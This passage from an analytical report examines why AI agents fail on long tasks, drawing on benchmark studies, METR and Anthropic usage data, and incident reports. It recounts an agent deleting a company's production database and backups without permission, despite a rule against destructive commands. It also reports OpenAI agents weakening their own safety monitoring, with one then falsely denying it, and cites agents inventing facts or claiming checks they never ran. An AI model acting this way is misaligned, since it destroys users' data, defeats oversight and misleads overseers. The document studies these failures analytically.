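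The two models also failed for different reasons. Memory limits accounted for 18 percent of the GPT model's failures but 2 percent of the Claude model's, while problems with the environment accounted for about a third of Claude's. Both models are now old, and the paper identifies them inconsistently, as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in the text but as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a figure caption.

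The reported shares of failures also don't support two of the paper's conclusions. The first is that catastrophic forgetting, where an agent stops applying an earlier instruction or fact, is one of the main bottlenecks on long tasks. But the results for each model leave only about 3 percent of failures for forgetting and false assumptions combined. The second is that the mix of failures shifts as tasks get longer, but the paper breaks the shares down by setting and by model, not by length. The evidence that success drops sharply on longer tasks is stronger than the evidence for the paper's explanation of the drop.

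The labels are uncertain too. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61. If they assigned each category about as often as the model did, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the runs. The model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, with a kappa of 0.84, but a second expert might have disagreed with both.

### Where the error enters

For each of 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded the earliest error that led to the final failure, how it spread, and whether anything in the transcript contradicted it. Most of the runs came from multi-agent systems answering questions that require web research. A fresh copy of Claude labelled each transcript. The team does not report how well these labels agree with human labels, and expects that a human check would change some of them.

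Their definitions are unusually close to the two explanations. "Decision" errors, in which the agent had adequate information but made a wrong choice, were the largest group, at 42 percent. "Specification" errors, in which the brief was defective and the agent could not have known, made up 4 percent. In another 26 percent of runs, the agent invented a fact or claimed to have made a check it had never made. Misread or overlooked observations accounted for 11 percent.

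The table sorts the categories of the three studies by cause, with shares where the studies allow it.

| Cause | MAST | HORIZON | The 95 failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Acting against its own reasoning (13%); missing or wrong checks (17%) | Planning error; build-up of earlier errors | Wrong decision despite adequate information (42%) |
| Context handling | Lost history; restarted conversation; ignored message | Forgotten constraint; memory limit; unnoticed change in the environment | Misread or overlooked observation (11%) |
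| Missing context | Information that another agent withheld (1%) | Ill-defined instruction | Defective brief (4%) |
| Scope | Disobeying the task or role (13%); drifting off the task (7%); stopping too early or not knowing when to stop | Partly understood instruction | No separate category |
| More than one | Failing to ask for clarification (7%); repeating finished steps | False assumption | Invented fact (26%); garbled handover between agents (8%) |
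| Neither explanation | None | Disturbance in the environment | Faulty tool or outside system (8%) |

HORIZON groups ill-defined and partly understood instructions together as instruction errors, although they have different remedies. In one example, a user asks for a list of "churned users" without defining the term. The agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the company uses another definition. If that definition isn't written down anywhere the agent can look, the problem is missing context. In another example, the user asks the agent to change the permissions on all files "except those of mine", and the agent changes all of them, misapplying a limit it had been given.

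An invented fact can also have different causes. If an agent needs an access code that nobody gave it and makes one up, it lacked information, but it also guessed when it could have asked. If it had the code and copied it wrongly, more information wouldn't have helped.

Someone could cite the same transcripts for either explanation, depending on which failures they count as context failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown of MAST that allows a rough calculation. Context failures come to 19 percent if they include only failing to ask, drifting off the task, and restarting, withholding or ignoring messages. Adding disobeyed instructions brings the total to 32 percent. Adding lost history, repeating finished work and not knowing when to stop brings it to 63 percent. The last two arguably belong because an agent that repeats finished work has overlooked its own history,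 and one that doesn't know when to stop has misjudged what counts as done.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a qualitative study of 900 transcripts, found four recurring kinds of failure, three of which involve information. Agents guessed how a database was organised when they could have looked, replaced missing items with plausible substitutes, and let irrelevant data mislead them. The fourth was fragile execution, such as malformed commands and endless loops. The guesses about databases were errors in using tools as much as failures to understand the task, so again the two explanations are hard to tell apart by reading transcripts.

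### What a transcript cannot show

The gap between 42 percent and 4 percent supports the reliability explanation less strongly than it appears to. Benchmark questions come with complete instructions and a known answer, so there is little missing context to find. HORIZON screened out missing context even more thoroughly, at least for websites and operating systems, by starting with tasks that an agent could already complete every time.

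Missing context also leaves little trace in a transcript. Suppose the agent fixes the double charge and then alters last month's invoices. The transcript shows a correct diagnosis, a working repair, passing tests and a polite closing message. A labeller who, like the agent, didn't know the credit-note rule would probably count the run as a success.

A visible error may not be the original one. In most of the 95 runs, a person had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin before that step in 37 of 88 cases, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption, and after it in 11. HORIZON's labelling rules for its example runs prioritise the cause closest to the visible failure, so the labels may miss an earlier mistake.

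Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's filter rejected a request and ended the session. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed 21 of these 25 failures on an agent other than the coordinator, even though the rejected request was the coordinator's.

Context handling appears more important by another measure from the same study. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run ended. In 41 of those, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One, for example, noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. So although misread or overlooked information started 11 percent of the failures, in 63 percent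 an agent later overlooked or disregarded information that could have stopped the failure.

This fits the idea that agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures* likewise concludes that failures of repair, checking and agreement matter more than isolated first errors. But both studies included only failed runs. When an agent uses the evidence and repairs its error, the run tends to succeed and is therefore excluded. Wang, Wen and colleagues also report that no response to an error fully removed it. This result follows almost entirely from their method, because they recorded only errors whose consequences reached the end of the run.

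*Think Locally, Explain Globally* uses the MAST labels to compare failed runs with successful ones, which is better than looking only at failed runs. Repeated steps were common in both, so repeating a step is a weak sign that a run will fail. Wrong checks were much more common in failed runs, but this is partly circular. The label means that an agent approved an incorrect result, and successful runs have fewer incorrect results to approve.

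The same label can also cover several causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues found wrong checks in 44 of their runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a garbled handover, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. Better checking might have caught all of them, but the checker would have needed to look at different things depending on the cause, such as where a claimed fact came from or whether the task was the one the user had asked for.

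Identifying a cause also doesn't show that removing it would have prevented the failure. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed, so fixing the first might not have helped. The team judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have repeated it. The team based these judgements on reading records of the runs, since nobody reran the agents with the cause removed.

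Using a model as the labeller adds another source of error. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, and they disagreed about the detailed causes. The task was harder because the models saw only the end of each run, but their disagreement is still a reason to distrust small differences between categories.

### A deleted production database

Agents in benchmarks rarely get the chance to do serious damage, and none of the 95 runs changed a system outside the test. The evidence on failures with real consequences comes from incidents.

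PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided, without asking, to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access key that PocketOS had created for another purpose.

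The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the backups stored in the same volume. The newest remaining backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

Crane's account contains little evidence of an execution error, such as meaning to delete one volume and typing the identifier of another. The agent apparently deleted the volume it had chosen, with a command that worked as intended, so carrying out its steps more accurately would not have saved the database.

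The agent deleted the volume partly out of ignorance. When Crane asked it why, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked whether the volume was shared. But it could have looked up much of what it didn't know. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes documentation stating that the same kind of deletion is permanent. Missing context is information that an agent can't look up, so these gaps don't qualify. The extent of the access key's permissions is a better candidate, since Crane writes that PocketOS didn't know it either and that Railway gave no warning when it issued the key.

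Misjudged scope is the best-supported explanation. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions included a rule against destructive, irreversible commands unless the user explicitly requested them. A colleague who had read that rule would probably not have concluded that deleting a storage volume was fine, even though the rule's wording concerned git, a program that tracks changes to code, and might not cover storage if read literally.

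Misjudged scope explains more of the case than not knowing what the volume held, though the agent's failure to check made the result far worse. If the agent had known the volume held live data, it would presumably have left it alone, but it might have deleted a different volume without asking. If it had understood that it had no permission to delete storage, it would have stopped and asked, even if it knew nothing about the volume's contents.

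Railway's design determined how much damage the mistake did. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for both. With that delay, the agent's misjudgement could have caused only a brief outage.

The evidence for ignorance is weaker than the evidence for misjudged scope. The agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, but the only evidence of what it believed at the time is the explanation it wrote afterwards in answer to an angry user. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The explanation opens with a rule against guessing, which Gizmodo took to be one of the agent's instructions, so part of the explanation may repeat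 the prompt. Futurism also warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis. Crane has a stake in the matter too, since he blames two suppliers and had contacted lawyers.

Accounts of the same event differ on its cause. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, states in an AI-generated summary that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Crane reports only that the agent chose a drastic way round an obstacle, not that it misunderstood the task. He blames Cursor, Railway and the way the backups were stored.

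HORIZON's labelling rules wouldn't settle it, because the label would depend on how one person read one sentence in the agent's instructions. Under the rules, that person checks whether an action violates an explicit constraint before checking whether it rests on an unsupported claim. They would label the deletion an instruction error if they thought the rule about git extended to storage, and a false assumption if they didn't.

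### OpenAI's disclosures

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

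Another case bears more directly on scope. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. They seem to have made the same mistake as the PocketOS agent, assuming that a legitimate task permitted whatever would help to finish it. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said that it had no satisfying explanation.

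One of the two agents then falsely denied what it had done. That is hard to reconcile with an honest misreading, because an agent that believed it had permission would have had no obvious reason to deny anything. The denial might have been an ordinary false statement, of the kind models make when they lose track of what they have done. Or the agent may have acted despite recognising that the action was off limits. In that case, neither unreliability nor missing context explains what it did, and clearer instructions would not have made it safe to leave unsupervised. OpenAI couldn't tell which of these happened, even though it presumably has the full transcripts and the model itself.

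We can't tell from these incidents how common each kind of failure is. They became public because the consequences were serious or because a company chose to disclose them, and nobody has published the number of uneventful runs to compare them with. An agent that deletes a database gets into the news, while one that miscounts a day in a billing calculation may cost a few customers a few dollars, and a test or a reviewer often catches the error first. Incident reports therefore overstate the share of failures that come from misjudged scope combined with broad access, while benchmark transcripts understate it, because their agents have clear instructions and little to break. The reasons reviewers give for rejecting agents' code come from work between these extremes.

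## Benchmark success compared with usable work

An agent can pass every test in a benchmark and still produce work that people don't want to use. This gap is often cited as evidence that agents lack context, but it may also arise because real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks and human reviewers are stricter than automatic tests. The gap supports the context explanation only if these differences can't account for it.

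### Newcomers and maintainers

The clearest measure of how much context helps comes from human performance. Kwa and colleagues point out that a program's maintainers may remember its past bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether their organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

The researchers took five recent issues that maintainers had already resolved in one of METR's own code repositories and split one of them in two, making six tasks. Outside contractors attempted four of the tasks, and maintainers scored their work as they would any proposed change.

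| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash when saving a chart | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

The contractors and maintainers did nearly the same work, so task difficulty can't explain why the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Most of the difference probably comes from the maintainers' knowledge of the code, although they may also have been better programmers.

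The extra time varies much less than the ratios, from 64 to 93 minutes per task. Being new to the code therefore seems to add a little over an hour to each task rather than multiply its length. A check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects, is consistent with this. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Four fixes that they estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two that they estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours.

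If most of the time needed to learn the context is the same for any job, context matters a great deal for small jobs and much less for a full day's work. The samples are very small, though, and the contractor who worked on the statistical calculation had not produced an acceptable fix after 113 minutes. A newcomer may learn how the code is organised from an hour of reading, but won't learn unwritten rules that way.

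The result also changes how to read a time horizon, which METR bases on how long tasks take people new to the code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did about as well on the six tasks as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Suppose the engineer with the billing bug thinks she could fix it in 20 minutes. A skilled newcomer might need nearly two hours. If she compares the agent's horizon with her own time instead of the newcomer's, she will expect too much of the agent.

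The agents may have struggled for different reasons than the contractors. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one question was what DVC, a program for managing data, was. The three models, all now old, knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of them managed to write the comments in ten files. They may not have understood what the code was for, or they may have made a mistake somewhere in the ten files.

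The maintainers needed about three and a half minutes to score each attempt. For a job that takes them five minutes, checking the agent's work would use up most of the time it saved, so they would have little reason to delegate the job even to a fairly good agent.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also looked for the effect of realism within their own benchmark. They listed 16 features that make real work "messy" and gave each of their longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

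Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. This trend can't continue far beyond the benchmark. For a research paper with a messiness score of 12, it would predict a success rate about 70 percentage points lower than for the average task, which would put most agents below zero.

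Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are the most realistic. This is a fair warning about the headline figure, but messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate. Agents also improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

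Messiness doesn't measure missing context, because only a few of its 16 features concern what the agent knows or how it understands the task, such as having to gather information or guess how the scorer will weigh two goals. Most of the others make a task hard even for someone who knows everything about it, for example because the environment changes by itself, a mistake is irreversible, or the agent can't check its answer. Several of these make it harder to recover from mistakes, which should hurt an unreliable agent most. The researchers also chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the measured effect is probably too large.

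One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict how missing information will affect performance. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. In one version, the question mentioned the "AR report". The other version left out the report's name and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People took 24 minutes on the first version and 53 on the second, but o1 had a higher success rate on the second, 50 percent compared with 34. The report was called the "ARA report", so when o1 was given the name "AR report", it often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without a name, it searched more widely.

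### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

METR (2026) had the same code graded in two ways to separate the effect of stricter grading from that of harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified normally counts an issue as resolved if the agent's patch, or proposed change to the code, passes a set of tests. In the study, published in March, project maintainers also decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code.

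Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so if maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

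After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points, and the maintainers accepted only about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The human baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. If the true baseline were between 55 and 81 percent, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 30 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

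The choice of grader had a large effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when its patches were graded by tests and about 8 minutes when they were graded by maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short. But the tasks and patches were the same in both cases, so harder or longer tasks can't explain the difference.

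What matters for the two explanations is why the maintainers said no. They chose one of three main reasons.

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch causes a fault elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is too long-winded, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

The first two reasons concern code that behaves incorrectly in ways the tests missed, just as the billing tests missed customers who switch plans on the last day of a month. Rejections for these reasons fit the reliability explanation, although an agent can also write such code because it misunderstood the issue.

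Code quality is harder to classify because it covers two complaints. Long-winded code is a fault in any project, while breaking one project's conventions is a context failure. That failure counts as missing context only if the agent had no way to learn the convention, and many conventions are visible in the surrounding code. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in this respect. All these models worked on the same issues in the same repositories, so if rejections for quality came only from information that no agent could find, the models should have had similar trouble. Much of the problem must therefore lie in how well a model writes code or uses what it can see.

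The comparison with people was also unequal. Human contributors usually revise a patch after maintainers comment on it, so the finished patch contains some of the maintainers' knowledge. The agents had one attempt and received no comments. But the review was lenient about tests, because the maintainers ignored any lack of new ones in the patches. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems.

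Automatic tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI notes that open-source issues and patches often come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. A test may then accept only one particular solution and fail other valid ones. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

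The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Strong local conventions could explain these differences, but so could one strict reviewer, since Sphinx and pytest each had a single maintainer.

### Developers who know their code

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025, tested people working in real repositories with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 246 tasks to 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

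The slowdown measured in METR's first trial has probably ended. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, developers from that trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Many developers also withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too small.

The original trial still suggests that unwritten knowledge matters. AI slowed developers down more on issues they knew well, and some of them said the models lacked knowledge of the repository that developers used without thinking about it. The researchers listed this as one likely cause of the slowdown, along with low reliability, since developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. The trial doesn't show how much each contributed, because it varied access to AI, not what the AI knew. The greater slowdown on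 familiar issues may also reflect that people finish work they know well quickly without AI, which leaves less time to save.

METR then gave an agent some of the same work to do alone. *Research Update* (METR, August 2025) compared automatic scoring with manual review for one model on 18 tasks. It found that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR warned that tests may overestimate how agents perform in the real world.

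The human solutions to these jobs changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later merge study. A larger change has more room for errors, missing explanations and breaches of convention. METR's own staff also reviewed the work knowing that an agent had written it. The near-total rejection therefore doesn't show that unwritten knowledge matters more on large jobs. The merge study is better evidence of a gap, because its reviewers were the projects' own maintainers and didn't know who had written each patch.

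### Freelance projects

The gap between benchmarks and paid work was widest outside software. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

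In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Those agents are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the reasons they failed are still informative. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46 percent of failed projects, incomplete work in 36 percent, damaged or unusable files in 18 percent, and inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one drawing to the next, in 15 percent. Some projects had more than one problem.

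Hardly any of these failures point to missing context. The researchers excluded projects that required contact with the client, and a freelancer had completed each remaining project from the brief. Knowing more about the client wouldn't stop an agent from delivering a damaged file or redrawing the house. Some of the "poor quality" may reflect a taste that the freelancer understood and the agent didn't, but much of it was work that no client would want.

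Inexperience with the type of work is a more likely cause. Epoch AI listed this first among the reasons a software time horizon doesn't carry over to other jobs. In spring 2025, the best agents completed a little over 40 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a computer desktop. People completed about 73 percent, taking around two minutes per task. The agents did worse because they were bad at using a mouse and a screen. The tasks are too short for small errors to accumulate over hundreds of steps, and they involve no company secrets.

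GPT-6 Astra completed 67 percent of the freelance software tasks in SWE-Clar after questioning the client. The agents in SWE-Clar were about a year newer than those that scored 2.5 percent, they wrote code, and automatic tests judged their work. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

### What "well-specified" leaves out

From mid-August to late October 2026, a small team from METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. In one year, the models had made as much progress on benchmarks as in the two years before October 2025.

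The factor of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public argument relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores and that METR implies it saw stronger evidence. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

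The finding applies only to "well specified" tasks. A program or a language model can grade these, so somebody has already decided what counts as done. The finding doesn't cover work where the agent must find that out, or where a good result depends on unwritten preferences. METR warned that it might be overstating the acceleration if progress on such messy tasks was slower. The finding is strong evidence that agents are getting better at carrying out tasks with clear requirements, but it can't show whether they are getting better at working out the requirements.

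Slower progress on messy tasks wouldn't by itself prove the context explanation, because companies can train their models on almost anything that a program can grade. If two tasks required the same background knowledge, a model could still do better on the one that resembled its training. METR regards this kind of training as one reason gradable tasks tend to overestimate real-world performance. To avoid the problem, its researchers would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which is difficult.

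In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, models failed to design useful evaluations. This could be partly a context failure, because a useful evaluation has to meet METR's needs, which its own researchers know better than any model does. Newsroom America describes a different task, in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging a written argument takes little or no inside knowledge of an organisation, so the models probably had most of what they needed, and more background would not have closed the gap.

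## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that sell agents log how long an agent worked, whether the user approved its actions one by one, and who ended the turn. Users usually don't explain why they watch an agent closely or leave it alone, whereas a maintainer who rejects a patch can give a reason. The companies rely on a model that reads the transcripts to infer users' reasons, so the inferred reasons are the weakest part of the data.

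### How long an agent works at a stretch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measures a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly after mid-January.

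The median is a poor measure of how far people trust the agent, because many turns are short only because the request is small. If the engineer asks what a function does, the agent may answer in 45 seconds and stop because it has finished. Similarly, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 percent of turns in OpenAI's Codex used no external tool during one week of June.

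Anthropic also measured turn lengths only in interactive sessions, where a user can reply. Someone who wants an agent to work through the night may well start it from a script instead. According to a later Anthropic study, such non-interactive use is a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, so the published records leave out many of the runs with the most autonomy.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

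By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. If interruptions are independent, a four-turn session has a 19 percent chance of at least one interruption for a new user and a 31 percent chance for an experienced one.

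These two trends are consistent. A user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. Once she stops approving commands, interrupting is her only way to step in before the turn ends. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring its actions instead of approving each one. They may also be taking on harder tasks, which would need more intervention however they were supervised.

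Growing trust is the natural explanation for the rise in auto-approval with use, but the comparison has two weaknesses. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the rest from the start. Their 750th session also came later than their tenth, often with a newer model and a better product, so some of the apparent growth in trust may be a sensible response to a better agent.

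People supervised simple work more closely than complex work on Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Claude, which labeled the records, identified some human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when there was none. If people granted autonomy according to how likely the agent was to fail, they should supervise complex work more closely. Anthropic suggests that people probably supervise it less because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps.

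The severity of a possible mistake seems to matter more. Only 0.8 percent of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Either few tasks require such actions or people take those actions themselves.

### Why the work stops

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons the work stopped. The table lists the common reasons and the explanation each fits best.

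| Who stopped | Reason | Share | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Context (scope) |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Context (missing information) |
| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Context (scope or missing information) |
| Agent | To ask for credentials or access | 12% | Security |
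| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% | Context (scope), or caution |
| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Either |
| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Either, or just speed |
| User | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | Neither |
| User | To take the next step personally, such as testing or deployment | 7% | Habit, accountability or caution |
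| User | To change the requirements | 5% | Context (scope) |

The agent's stated reasons for stopping heavily favor the context explanation, but that is to be expected. An agent doesn't stop to report a mistake it hasn't noticed, such as counting a day twice, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But nobody checked whether it asked at the right moments, and in the experiments with deliberate gaps, agents from early 2026 missed many of those gaps.

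The users' reasons are weaker evidence than they could be because the largest category, at 32 percent of interruptions, combines the two explanations. It includes interruptions that supply missing context ("We issue credit notes here") and those that correct slips ("you counted the 31st twice"). If all of them supplied context, context problems, including changed requirements, would account for at least 37 percent of interruptions. If all of them corrected slips, the figure could be as low as 5 percent. The published list omits the reasons for another third of interruptions.

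Interruptions are also only a small part of the correcting that people do. Even experienced users interrupted to add context or correct the agent in about 3 percent of turns. A typical turn lasts 45 seconds, so it's easier to wait for the agent to finish and put the correction in the next message, which doesn't count as an interruption. Mistakes that a user finds a week later aren't counted either.

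### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic infers from its data that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, unreliability and poor understanding of context and scope don't fully explain the limit, and some of it comes from habit, unfamiliarity or the design of the product.

Anthropic's main argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped in length with each new model if better models were the only cause. The steady growth suggests that users were also building trust, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from daily improvements to the product.

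But the growth could be smooth even if a better model caused it, because users have to discover what the model can do and may spend weeks giving it gradually longer tasks. The chart also may not be entirely smooth. The newsletter Latent Space described a dip in January and February, when the number of users suddenly doubled, followed by a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

The dip also shows how much a changing mix of users can move such a figure. Suppose one in 500 of regular users' turns lasts more than 45 minutes, and new users have no turns that long. If each group accounts for half of all turns, one turn in 1,000 passes 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users' share then rises to three quarters, only one turn in 2,000 is that long, and the percentile falls although nobody has changed their behaviour. A shift in the other direction would raise the percentile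 without any gain in trust or capability. Anthropic says it can't separate these effects, and suggests that a return from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work also contributed to the dip.

The company's second piece of evidence is its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people adjusting autonomy to match ability, but it doesn't show that any ability was going unused.

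METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, when the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is in human working time and an agent might finish a five-hour task in about an hour. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unattended work, so the remaining gap isn't a sign of excessive caution.

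Establishing an overhang would require letting agents run longer than users normally do and finding that they still succeeded often enough. The auto-approval figures are the best substitute in these data. New users had access to the same models as experienced users, yet most of them approved each action manually, as the default setting required. Some of that caution was probably unnecessary, so a modest overhang is plausible, at least for new users, but the study can't show how large it is.

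Unreliability can also limit autonomy after models improve, because products were designed around it. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), Lance Martin of Anthropic recalled early attempts to build agents that work remotely while the user does something else. When models could manage only about an hour's work, the agent would soon hit an error and come back, so users gained little by leaving. Tools in which the user stays with the agent made more sense. If models improve and people go on using those tools, they will keep supervising closely out of habit. Martin also listed what a long unattended run needs besides a capable model, such as credentials that the agent's code can't reach, a record that survives a crash, and memory of when the user wants to be asked.

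### What users bring to a session

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), supports the context explanation more strongly. It analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

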